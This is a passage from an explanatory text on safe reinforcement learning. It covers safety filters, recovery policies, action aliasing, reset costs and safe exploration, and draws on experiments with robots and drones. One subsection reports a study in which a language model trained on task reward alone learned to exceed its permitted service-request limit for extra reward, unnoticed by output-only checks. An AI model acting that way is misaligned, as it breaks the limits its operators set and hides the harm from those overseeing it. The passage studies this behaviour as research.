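4. The learning algorithm converges on ordinary tasks of this kind. Its own requirements, such as sufficient exploration, must also hold behind the filter.
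5. The same filter runs when the policy is in use. The trained policy may still propose accelerating towards the pit, since the filter has always prevented it.

If the filter is perfect and the agent starts in a safe state, no failures occur during training, whatever actions the algorithm proposes, including the random actions of an untrained policy. If the environment is also stationary, the filtered task is an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such processes also converges on the filtered task.

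The performance guarantee also covers nearly optimal policies. Suppose the algorithm finds a policy whose value in the filtered task is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value from every safe starting state. If that policy runs through the same filter, its value is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any policy could achieve without ever failing.

### Why a perfect filter costs no final performance

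The proof compares two decision problems. In the filtered task, the agent can propose any action, but the filter may replace it. In the original task with a strict safety requirement, the agent may choose only safe actions. For any estimate $V$ of later reward, the best choice has the same value in both:

$$\max_{a} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \Big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big] \Big\}.$$

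The filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. The two sides are therefore equal, and the optimal values in both problems satisfy the same equation. With a discount factor below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the optimal values are equal.

In the cart example, all three proposals at cell 5 with speed 3 lead to the same result. The agent has no real choice there, but neither does an agent that knows about the pit and has to avoid it. This argument does not hold for the filter with a speed limit of 1, because there are safe actions that filter can never output.

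The comparison is with policies that never fail, which may earn less than policies that sometimes fail. A perfect filter would rule out the gap in the example room, just as early termination with a heavy penalty did. The stricter requirement causes this loss, and the theorem does not remove it.

The proof also doesn't guarantee that training a large neural network will find the best safe policy, only that a perfect filter leaves that policy available. The convergence results that Oh and colleagues cite include one for Q-learning with a separate entry for each state and action, but large neural networks usually have no such proof.

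### Building a filter that works in practice

Listing every state, as in the cart example, is impossible for most robots. Oh and colleagues note that the classical method for calculating the largest safe set does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables. They therefore trained a *safety policy* to avoid failure and used it to build two approximate filters.

The *value-based filter* uses a learned estimate of how safe a state or action is. If the estimate is too low, the safety policy takes over. This is fast, but an error in the estimate can let a dangerous action through.

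The *rollout-based filter* simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the safety policy. It allows the action only if the simulated robot comes to a stop without failing first. If the cart is at cell 5 with speed 3 and the proposed action is to keep that speed, the simulated cart ends in the pit despite braking afterwards, so the filter would brake immediately. The filter needs an accurate simulation, but not an estimate of safety.

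Stopping is a convenient end point because a stationary robot can often stay safe indefinitely. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) notes that slowing down leads many robots to a set of states known to be safe. However, if the safety policy is poor, the rollout-based filter will block actions from which a better policy could have recovered, so it can prevent every failure and still be more restrictive than a perfect filter.

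According to *Physical AI*, a filter on a real machine also needs up-to-date information about the machine's state, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when a calculation fails. Adding a filter only after training can make a policy perform worse. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) found in experiments with simulated and real drones that including the filter in training let the policy learn to account for it and improved the policy's performance.

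### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their two filters on a small car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for measuring reward and safety. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it received more reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall.

They trained for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, with five random seeds per method. One baseline was the same learning algorithm, SAC, without a filter and with episodes that ended at the first violation. The other was CPO, the method for constrained tasks that was also a baseline in the lava mazes.

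The rollout-based filter had no violations on either task in any of the five runs. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filters reached about the same final return as SAC with terminations. CPO earned much less in the same number of steps but caught up when training continued. On Circle, the rollout-based filter reached the highest return.

The theorem does not explain that higher return, because a filter cannot improve the best safe policy. The unfiltered learner could have found the same behaviour, so it probably got stuck or learned from less useful experience. Oh and colleagues suggest that on Circle, pursuing speed takes an unfiltered car towards the wall, while the filter keeps it collecting experience near the circle.

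The zero count is good evidence that the rollout-based filter worked in this simulator, but it covers only the training of the task policy. The safety policy had already trained for 2 million steps, 20 times as long as the task policy trained for Goal. A real robot would also need a simulation good enough to predict whether it could still stop.

### Final performance is not learning speed

The theorem concerns what the policy can eventually achieve and sets no limit on how long that takes. A method that reaches the best safe policy after 100,000 steps and one that takes 10 million both satisfy it. On a real machine that wears out, this difference could decide whether training is feasible.

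Like an early reset, a filter can speed up learning by sparing the agent experience that is useless for the task. It also keeps the episode going, so the agent can try another route from where it is. On Circle, the agent learned substantially faster with the rollout-based filter than with the other methods. The gain was smaller on Goal. Oh and colleagues think this is because many direct routes to the goal were already free of obstacles. They leave the general question of learning speed to future work.

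The total training per task also depends on how many tasks share the filter. The designer can reuse it for any number of tasks as long as the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. Training the safety policy takes as many steps as training 20 tasks at 100,000 steps each, so with a single task, most of the training would go into the safety policy.

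## Where the separation of task and safety breaks down

A task policy trained on reward alone can eventually match the best policy that never fails, but only if a perfect safety filter stays in place. In practice, the designer may remove the filter after training, the filter may block safe actions, and its overrides may disrupt the learning algorithm. For some agents, what counts as safe also depends on the task, which makes a separate safety mechanism harder to build.

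### Removing the filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would have left that space. Their filter used a model of the drone to check whether each proposed action allowed a safe path over the next 20 time steps. If it didn't, the filter changed the action as little as possible to allow one.

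During training, they also reduced the reward by $\alpha$ times the squared size of each correction and started episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe path. With $\alpha = 1$, filtering and these two changes together cut the share of training steps in violation from 82.8% to 0.22%. When they tested each change separately, filtering alone brought violations close to zero.

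When they switched the filter off for the final tests, however, every version violated constraints, including those trained behind the filter. Some also lost most of their return, which could be at most 250:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
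| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A policy behind a filter gets no feedback on what its unsafe proposals would have done. In the cart example, every proposal at cell 5 with speed 3 had the same result, so training did not favor braking. A larger penalty for corrections makes training favor it. With $\alpha = 10$, the drone flew as well without the filter as with it, but it still broke the limits.

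The simplest solution is to keep the filter on, as the separation theorem assumes. With the filter on, none of the policies violated a constraint in the final tests. The main drawback is computing time. In this simulator, each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the drone needed only 40% as many steps to reach a return of 200, so the total computing time roughly doubled. On a real drone, the number of steps would probably matter more than computing time.

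Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that ending episodes at violations instead of using the filter prevented the policy from converging. The untrained drone probably broke some limit almost immediately, like the walking robot with 60 limits that never earned any reward.

### Learning to do without the filter

Sometimes the filter can't be used after training, for example because it needs a powerful computer that won't be available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proposes a method, SAILR, that teaches the policy to avoid interventions so that it can later run without the filter.

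SAILR needs a backup policy $\mu$ that is usually safe from the starting state. It also needs an estimate $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ of the probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the backup policy acts from then on, with later failures discounted. The backup policy takes over when

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

which means that the proposed action is riskier than the backup policy's own choice by more than a threshold $\eta$. If an action has a 12% risk and the backup policy's action 10%, the difference is only 2 points. Recovery RL, which looks at the total risk, might intervene there even though the intervention would hardly help.

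After an intervention, the backup policy steers the robot to safety, but the learner doesn't see those steps. The learner's record ends with the proposed action, a reward of −1 and a move to an end state that it can never leave. An intervention is therefore a termination for the learner, even though nothing has gone wrong in the environment. Treating emergency stops as terminations made the lunar lander avoid them and do worse at its task, but here avoiding interventions is the aim.

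Wagener and colleagues assume that ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. If every state offers at least one action that the rule allows, a policy can always continue without an intervention and earn at least 0, which is better than −1. The best policy for the modified task therefore never triggers an intervention, so it behaves the same with and without the backup. For a policy that is only close to the best, they prove that

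$$\text{failure probability without interventions} \le \bar{Q}_0 + \frac{\eta + \sigma}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\bar{Q}_0$ is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the start, $\sigma$ limits how much the estimate can understate the risk at each step, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the trained policy's return falls short of the best. The failure probability is also discounted. The trained policy's risk is therefore about that of the backup policy, plus some error.

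That error can be large. With a discount factor of 0.99, returns can reach 100, but a policy that falls just one point short has $\varepsilon = 1$, and the bound then rules out nothing. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 would divide that term by 100, but it would also roughly double the limit on how much reward the agent might lose if the best policy sometimes needs actions that the rule blocks. The theorem explains why the method should work, but it would rarely be enough to certify a particular neural network.

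When a simulated cheetah had to keep one part of its body within a height range, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than methods for constrained tasks. One version, which used a simple rule to predict the height after the next action, had no violations during training, but its policy was consistently unsafe without the rule. Wagener and colleagues think the rule sometimes blocked every available action, so the policy couldn't learn to avoid interventions. Versions that looked several steps ahead produced policies that were safe on their own.

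SAILR only partly separates task and safety, because the task policy learns from a safety signal as well as from task reward. The safety signal is necessary if the policy must work without the filter, since task reward alone does not discourage it from proposing actions that the filter will correct.

### Overestimated danger

A filter can also be too cautious because it estimates risk under the wrong policy. Recovery RL's safety critic estimates how likely a violation is if the *task policy* continues after the proposed action. At first, the task policy has no skill, so the critic rates many harmless states as dangerous. The recovery policy then keeps the agent out of those states, and the agent never collects the experience that would correct the estimate.

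*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a beginner who has driven off a narrow road a few times and concludes that narrow roads are too dangerous to try. The beginner could practise there with an expert ready to take the wheel. The paper's critic therefore estimates the risk assuming that the *recovery policy* takes over after the proposed action. An action counts as too dangerous only if the recovery policy probably could not prevent a failure after it.

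With the best possible recovery policy, this critic would block only actions that lead to *dead ends*, states from which no policy can avoid failure. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic and every dead end leads to failure within $H$ steps, a threshold of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{H}$ keeps the agent out of dead ends. With $H = 5$ and $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$, the threshold is about 0.33. Any action that leads to a dead end scores at least the threshold, while an action after which the recovery policy can stay safe scores zero.

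They tested the method on simulated navigation tasks in which any violation ended the episode. In the three harder tasks, a simple point robot, a car and a four-legged robot had to reach a goal among hazards:

| Robot | Return, Recovery RL | Return, new method | Training violations, Recovery RL | Training violations, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.2 | 14.1 | 408 | 236 |
| Car | 1.8 | 15.4 | 1,006 | 786 |
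| Four-legged | 7.0 | 7.0 | 546 | 706 |

For the point robot, the new critic improved both reward and safety by a wide margin. The results for the other two were mixed. The four-legged robot had more violations during training, and the car's violation rate in the final tests rose from 4.3% to 9.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also changed more than the critic. They used a different method to train it on the recorded data, and they froze both the critic and the recovery policy during task training, whereas Recovery RL kept updating both. The table also leaves out violations in the two million steps they recorded beforehand.

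Another of their tests supports reusing a safety mechanism. They attached the finished critic and recovery policy to point-robot policies trained without regard for safety. The violation rate dropped from 75% to 0% over 500 test episodes, and the return fell from 12.6 to 10.6. For the four-legged robot, the violation rate dropped from 91% to 0.2%, but the recovery policy was in control for 78% of the time steps, so the robot's behaviour depended more on that policy than on the task policy.

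### Several proposals, one executed action

Even a filter that blocks only unsafe actions can make learning harder. Many filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, so several proposed actions lead to the same executed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this *action aliasing*.

Suppose a robot near a wall may drive at no more than 0.3 metres per second. The filter then executes $\phi(u) = \min(u, 0.3)$ for a proposed speed $u$. The best speed for the task is 0.2, but the policy currently proposes 0.5. Proposals of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all result in 0.3, with the same reward and next state. A learner that tries small changes around 0.5 therefore gets no signal that slowing down would help, and the robot may stay at 0.3.

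Where the learner loses information depends on how the designer adds the filter. If the filter is part of the environment, the learner estimates the value of each proposed action. A perfect estimate would be flat above 0.3, so its slope would not show the learner which way to improve. If the filter is part of the policy, the learner calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed action. That derivative is exactly zero above 0.3, so by the chain rule the policy update is also zero in this example. With several action dimensions, only the part of the update perpendicular to the safety limit disappears.

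The paper proves that both designs have the same optimal values, so the best safe policy still exists under aliasing but is harder to find. The design that places the filter in the environment is less vulnerable because learned value estimates are imperfect and rarely completely flat.

The experiments covered a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a building's energy system, with seven training runs for each method. For TD3, which learns a policy without randomness, putting the filter in the environment gave clearly better results than putting it inside the policy on all tasks except the pendulum. Several runs with the filter inside the policy did not converge. For A2C, which learns a policy with random actions, the two designs produced the same updates and therefore the same results.

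A penalty for corrections, such as the one Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used, gives the learner the missing reason to slow down to 0.3, and from there the task reward can guide it to 0.2. If the penalty is the squared difference between the proposed and executed speeds, it falls from 0.04 for a proposal of 0.5 to 0.01 for a proposal of 0.4. With similar additions, TD3 with the filter inside the policy matched or beat TD3 with the filter in the environment, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

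These penalties also bring back some of the tuning that separation was meant to avoid. For the pendulum, a large penalty made performance much worse in some cases. In the navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles, adding any of these penalties slightly reduced A2C's performance. The drone's return fell from 214.1 to 202.4 when $\alpha$ rose from 1 to 100.

### Abrupt switching

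Other filters switch entirely to a safe controller when the robot gets too close to a limit. The executed action then no longer depends on the action the agent proposed. The agent gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention, and its behaviour changes abruptly where the controller takes over.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, varied the distance between the safe controller's target and the task's target for a cart that balances a pole. The safe controller always steered the cart towards position 0, while the task was to hold it at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. The further apart the two targets were, the more the safe controller worked against the task policy.

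With targets of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, the frequency of interventions fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps. At about the same time, the error in the learned value estimates rose sharply and the policy stopped improving. Cao and colleagues suggest that, because interventions persisted, the learner had to estimate the value of actions it had almost never executed.

Their alternative blends the two actions:

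$$\tilde{a} = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}.$$

Here $m$ is the safety margin, which is 1 when the robot is clearly safe and 0 at the limit. The parameter $p$ sets how late the safe controller becomes strong, and the agent learns $p$ along with the task. With $p = 5$, the safe controller's share $\lambda$ is about 2% at a margin of 0.7, 22% at 0.3 and 60% at 0.1. At the limit, the safe controller has full control, as with an ordinary switch. Before then, the agent's proposal still affects the executed action, so the agent can tell better proposals from worse ones. Blending also reduces the random variation in the executed actions as the robot approaches the limit.

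Over five random seeds per task, the comparison with abrupt switching gave these averages:

| Task | Return, switching | Return, blending | Violations, switching | Violations, blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 384.5 | 477.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | −124.0 | −131.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Drone | 17.5 | 740.8 | 50 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 2,015.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The drone is the clearest case for blending. For the four-legged robot, the difference in return between blending and switching is much smaller than the variation between seeds, and switching did slightly better at glucose control. Abrupt switching doesn't always prevent learning, but it can when the safe controller and the task conflict. Blending also requires a safe controller that is reliable across the whole state space, which Cao and colleagues derived from a model of each system.

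### Training on rollouts from two policies

Algorithms such as PPO are designed to learn only from the current policy's own actions. When a recovery policy takes over for several steps, a standard update can treat the recovery policy's actions as the task policy's own.

One standard correction weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the task policy to its probability under the policy that chose it. But many recovery policies are deterministic, so they have no probability density for that ratio. Even where the correction is possible, the weights can become extreme. *SafeExplorer* reports that they made the variance of the updates up to 13 orders of magnitude higher than with its own method. Limiting the weights reduced the reward on the simulated Ant by 40%.

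SafeExplorer can simply leave the recovery steps out of the update because of how a rollout's probability depends on the policy. That probability is a product with one factor for each action and one for each response of the environment. Only the factors for the task policy's own actions depend on its parameters $\theta$, so only these remain in the gradient:

$$\nabla_{\theta} J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[G \sum_{k \in K} g_k\Big], \qquad g_k = \nabla_{\theta} \ln \pi_{\theta}(a_k \mid s_k).$$

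$K$ is the set of steps in which the robot is inside the safe region, where the task policy is in control. The vector $g_k$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action at step $k$ more likely, and $G$ is the return of the whole rollout, including the recovery steps. If the task policy acts for 20 steps, the robot recovers for 10, and the task policy acts for another 30, the sum includes only the task policy's 50 steps. A recovery with low reward still lowers $G$, so the task policy can learn to avoid the states that led to it.

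The method also calculates the value of a recovery instead of relying on the learned estimate. If a recovery takes 10 steps, earns no reward and ends in a state worth 100, it is worth $0.99^{10} \times 100 \approx 90$ at the start. This value is exact if the environment and the recovery policy are deterministic and the estimate of 100 is correct.

The corrected gradient does little to teach the robot what to do when the recovery policy is unreliable. On the Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall. SafeExplorer therefore also has the robot copy successful recoveries, which raised reward by about 2,500 points on the Ant and about 1,000 on the Go1, but lowered it slightly on the cheetah. The full method reached the success threshold on the Ant with all ten random seeds, while none of the five methods it was compared with reached it on any seed.

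The gradient is correct for the return that the two policies earn together, but it doesn't measure how well the task policy would do alone. The bound on the difference between these two returns is loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it is informative only if the task policy alone would spend less than 1% of its discounted time outside the region. The designer should therefore keep the recovery policy in use, as with a filter.

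### When safety depends on the task

A robot's filter can often use a fixed list of forbidden states, but a language model doing office work may have to follow rules that change between assignments. For example, the same request to an outside service may be allowed for one customer and forbidden for another. Designers may hope that a model that already follows such rules will keep following them while it trains on task reward alone.

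Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested this with a model of 4 billion parameters. In the main task, the model had to complete a set of jobs with local computing and requests to an outside service. The instructions stated how many requests it could make, but the tools also carried out requests beyond that limit. Programs checked that each training task of this kind met two conditions:

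- The model could reach the required goal without breaking a rule.
- Some way of breaking a rule earned more reward than any permitted way of doing the work.

One version of the model trained on task reward alone. Another lost 1 point of reward if it broke any rule during an attempt, even if it later put things right. Shen then compared both with the starting model on the same jobs under a restricted and an expanded allowance, with 48 attempts in each case:

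| Measure | Starting model | Task training | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, restricted allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, restricted allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, expanded allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three versions reached the minimum goal in every attempt, so the differences in safe completion come entirely from broken rules. Task training made the model better at the work (last row), but under the restricted allowance, the model achieved its higher output largely by exceeding its limit. A researcher who tested only the quantity and quality of the work would have seen improvement and missed the violations.

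The penalty worked without making the model needlessly cautious, since the model still used most of the extra allowance when permitted. As in the example room, the penalty has to be larger than any gain from a violation.

Some of the safe behaviour carried over to new tasks. In one set of 32 tasks, the rules for checking the work changed during the work. The model with safety training completed 89.1% of its attempts safely, compared with 53.1% for the model with task training, and both models did all the work. When Shen added the penalty only after task training had taught the model to break rules, the penalty removed only part of the problem.

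Mixing in tasks that did not reward violations delayed the damage but did not prevent it. When a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, 18.8% of test attempts under the restricted allowance broke a rule for extra reward, compared with 81.3% when all the tasks did, after the same amount of training. With further training on the mixed tasks, the rate rose to 97.9%. A safety test early in training could therefore have missed most of the eventual harm.

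These results cover one small model and tasks designed so that breaking a rule earns more reward. They don't show that task training damages safety when permitted work earns just as much, or how often ordinary training tasks contain conflicts between reward and rules. Shen expects that real training data contain some of these conflicts. It remains untested whether larger models learn more or fewer violations.

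A designer could restore the separation for a fixed limit on requests by having the tools reject any request over the limit. Rules that change during the work are harder to enforce this way because the tools must track what is currently permitted. If only a person can judge whether the model followed a rule, neither a filter nor an automatic penalty is readily available.

### When to rely on the separation

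A designer can reasonably train the task policy on reward alone if the following conditions hold:

1. **The safety mechanism stays on.** If it has to go, the policy must learn from interventions, and the designer should test it without the mechanism in a simulator first.
2. **The mechanism can recognize danger without knowing the task.** If the rules vary, it needs reliable information about which ones currently apply.
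3. **It leaves a safe way to do the task.** One test is to run a policy known to be safe and successful through the filter. Frequent interventions suggest that the filter overestimates danger, perhaps because its critic judges an unskilled policy.
4. **The learner attributes each action correctly.** Relabelled records achieve this with a replay buffer, and the corrected gradient does so for algorithms such as PPO.
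5. **Interventions become rarer during training.** If they level off while the error of the value estimates rises, the filter may be blocking learning. A small penalty for corrections or a smoother takeover may help.
6. **Breaking the rules doesn't pay, or is impossible.** Safety tests should include tasks where a violation would earn more reward, and the designer should repeat them until training ends.

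## What a reset costs and what it cannot undo

A simulator can reset in a moment and restore everything, but resetting a physical robot takes time, labour and sometimes repairs, and can't bring back whatever the robot has destroyed. Designers can reduce both the work and the damage by training the agent to undo its own actions, or by letting it explore only states it can return from.

### The price of an attempt

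Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured what practice requires on a cheap robot arm. One policy moved a cube from the table to a tray and another moved it back, so each success left the cube ready for the next attempt. Neither policy learned during the test. A person stepped in only to set up the cube or to fetch it when it was out of reach.

On average, each success took 50 seconds of robot time, 2.3 seconds of human help and 7,690 degrees of joint movement, a rough measure of wear. The robot spent about a quarter of its time returning the arm to its home position and checking where the cube was. The arm's wrist needed refitting after the first two of five sessions.

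The time spent on resets adds up because training takes many attempts. Each reset the robot signalled for took a person 8.8 seconds. At that rate, the 1,000 resets in the earlier 10,000-step example would take almost two and a half hours of labour, and someone would have to stand by the whole time.

### Learning to undo

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together. The *forward policy* attempts the task, and the *reset policy* brings the environment back to a starting state:

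1. The forward policy proposes an action $a$ in state $s$.
2. The program looks up $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, the reset policy's estimated return after that action. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this is the estimated probability of getting back (ignoring discounting).
3. If the estimate is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. This is an *early abort*.
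4. Otherwise the forward policy continues, and the reset policy takes over at the end of the attempt.
5. If the reset policy fails $N$ times in a row, a person resets the environment.

An early abort resembles the switch to a recovery policy in Recovery RL, but it happens when the reset policy might not be able to get back, rather than when a violation is predicted. As the reset policy learns to return from more places, the forward policy can explore further.

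In the 2017 simulations, a robot that pushed a puck to a target learned somewhat more slowly than with ordinary training, but it reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with ordinary training and ended up with a much higher reward, probably because it wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff. The ordinary agents got a manual reset after every episode, even when nothing had gone wrong, so these counts are a better measure of labour than of damage.

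Resets also give the agent practice. In another task, the agent had to swing a ball into a cup. An agent with neither manual resets nor a reset policy kept the ball in the cup after catching it, since that earned the maximum reward, so it never learned to catch the ball from below.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. They also acknowledge that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

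The best value of $N$ depends on how much work a manual reset takes. With four attempts instead of one, the puck-pushing robot needed 2.5 times fewer manual resets but lost up to a quarter of its reward. Telrandhe and Sharma tried a similar rule on their arm, which signaled for help after two failures in a row. The rule saved no robot time, apparently because failures didn't come in streaks. The policy that filled the tray succeeded in 8 of 13 attempts right after a failure, about the same rate as its 28 of 47 overall. With only five sessions, they could not establish which rule was better.

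### Robots that practise with few resets

By 2026, much of this research started from large pretrained models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Find Something You Can't Do* that a robot able to restore any scene might already have most of the skills it is supposed to learn. Their system therefore leaves the scene as it is. A second model identifies which tasks from a fixed list are possible in the workspace and favours those with a low recent success rate. It also judges each attempt by comparing images from before and after.

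Average success on eight real tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and needed a person to restore the scene 30 times, or about once every 12 minutes. That is far less work than resetting the scene by hand after every attempt, but someone still has to stay nearby.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, tested in simulation what happens as resets become rarer. They trained two models to put objects on or in containers, with several tasks sharing one scene:

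| Scene reset | Success, OpenVLA | Success, SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| After every task | 65% | 65% |
| After every 4 tasks | 37% | 25% |
| After every 32 tasks | 0% | 2% |

One cause was the arm's starting position. The models had learned from demonstrations that usually began in a fixed pose, but the arm began each new task wherever the last one had left it. Returning only the arm to its home position, which needs no human help, raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points when the scene was reset every 4 tasks and by 10 points when it was reset every 32. Telrandhe and Sharma had the same problem on their real arm, where one policy failed all five attempts until they added a return to the home position.

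The other cause was that objects drifted out of reach. Every attempt then failed, so the model had no successes to learn from. Wu and colleagues added a reset whenever an object fell off the table or left the robot's reach. With a routine reset every 32 tasks, this raised success from 14% to 64%. This rule also worked best when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets. Training the model to put objects back itself was no better than the fixed schedule, partly because the robot could also lose objects while practising that. The rule depends on tracking the objects, which is easy in a simulator but requires reliable vision on a real robot.

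Less frequent resets also had the benefit of exposing SpatialVLA to more untidy scenes during training. When objects overlapped, a version trained with a reset every 4 tasks succeeded 64.3% of the time, compared with 55.2% for one trained with a reset after every task.

A third approach automates the reset. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write the programs that restore the scene and check for success, with human feedback during the set-up. If a robot exceeds a safety limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the program resets the scene. People then do their part only once, and many robots can use the result. But such a program can only reverse changes that the robot can reverse. For example, it can put a pin back in its starting position, but someone else has to replace a broken pin.

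### Keeping a way back

Early aborts rely on a learned guess about whether the agent can return. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) had earlier turned a similar idea into a formal requirement in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They note that most exploration algorithms assume *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails when a mistake is irreversible, such as crashing a helicopter.

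Suppose someone recalls the agent at time $T$, when it is in state $s_T$. An exploration policy is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim \beta}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_M\big(\text{the agent reaches home from } s_T \text{ under } \pi_r\big)\Big] \ge \delta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's belief about which environment $M$ it is in. The average also covers the states the agent may be in when it is recalled. The agent must use the same return policy in every environment it considers possible. If the way home is equally likely to be left or right at a fork, and the wrong turn is fatal, a way home certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of taking it.

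A list of safe states can't express this requirement. Suppose each crossing of a rotten bridge has a 5% chance of destroying the robot. The robot then has a $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ chance of being home after two round trips, and a $0.95^6 \approx 74\%$ chance after three. If the required level is 80%, two round trips are acceptable but three are not, even though both plans visit the same states. The perfect safety filter could use a fixed set of safe states because it required certainty.

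Planning with an average of the possible environments is not enough either. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is equally likely to be unlocked or permanently jammed. The true chance of getting home is 50%. But in the averaged model, every push has a 50% chance of opening the door, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get through eventually.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. They therefore use a stricter requirement that is easier to calculate. It keeps the averaged model but adds a negative correction for each uncertain action:

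$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s,a,s') - \bar{P}(s,a,s')\big)\big],$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average of the possible transition probabilities $P$. For the door, the correction is −0.25 for each of the two outcomes, or −0.5 per push. The estimated chance $v$ of getting home then satisfies $v = -0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5v$, which gives $v = 0$. This is safely below the true 50%, but it would also rule out going through the door if the designer required only a 40% chance of return. If the agent's belief is sound, the stricter requirement never accepts an unsafe policy, at the price of rejecting some safe ones.

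### Limits on both harm and return

A way home does not prevent harm, since a robot can dent a table and still drive back. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, therefore set separate limits for safety and return. If $X_t$ is the state at time $t$ and a run lasts until time $T$, each plan for steering the system must satisfy

$$\Pr(X_t \text{ is safe}) \ge 1-\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } t \le T, \qquad \Pr(X_T \text{ is in the reset region}) \ge 1-\xi.$$

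The *reset region* is the set of states from which a reset is possible. In a simulator it can include every state, but on a real system it may be small. For example, operators often cannot restart a batch chemical reactor once irreversible reactions begin.

The method starts with at least one plan known to meet both limits. It runs such a plan repeatedly, estimates both probabilities for similar plans, and calculates how uncertain those estimates are. It then tries the most uncertain plan whose pessimistic estimates meet both limits. Brogat-Motte and colleagues assume the system responds smoothly to changes in the plan and the designer has a bound on how abruptly the two probabilities can change. They prove that, with high probability, every plan the method tries stays within the limits.

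The safety limit applies to each moment separately, so it can allow every run to be unsafe at some point. Suppose ten equally likely runs are each unsafe for a different tenth of the time. At any moment, 90% of them are safe, which satisfies $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but none is safe from start to finish.

The proof also requires many repeated runs of each plan. The only test used a simulated object moving on a plane, and strict limits kept the method from exploring much of what the object could do. After 1,000 rounds, the mean squared error of its safety predictions across all plans was 0.70 with both limits at 0.1, compared with 0.002 without limits.

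### Exploring with no resets at all

All these methods give up some exploration for safety. An agent that refuses to do so faces a problem described by Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They prove that it will eventually destroy itself or lose the ability to, given four premises:

- The agent lives one continuous life, and nobody restarts the environment.
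- The agent can't rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- It is *asymptotically optimal*, which means that in every such environment its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. An agent in a trap can meet this standard, because nothing it could do there would be better.
- In the true environment, no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption.

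The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent gives up some behaviour, such as jumping off a roof, after ten attempts, although the opportunity keeps coming up.
2. There is another possible environment that matches the true one so far, but in which the eleventh jump brings maximal reward forever.
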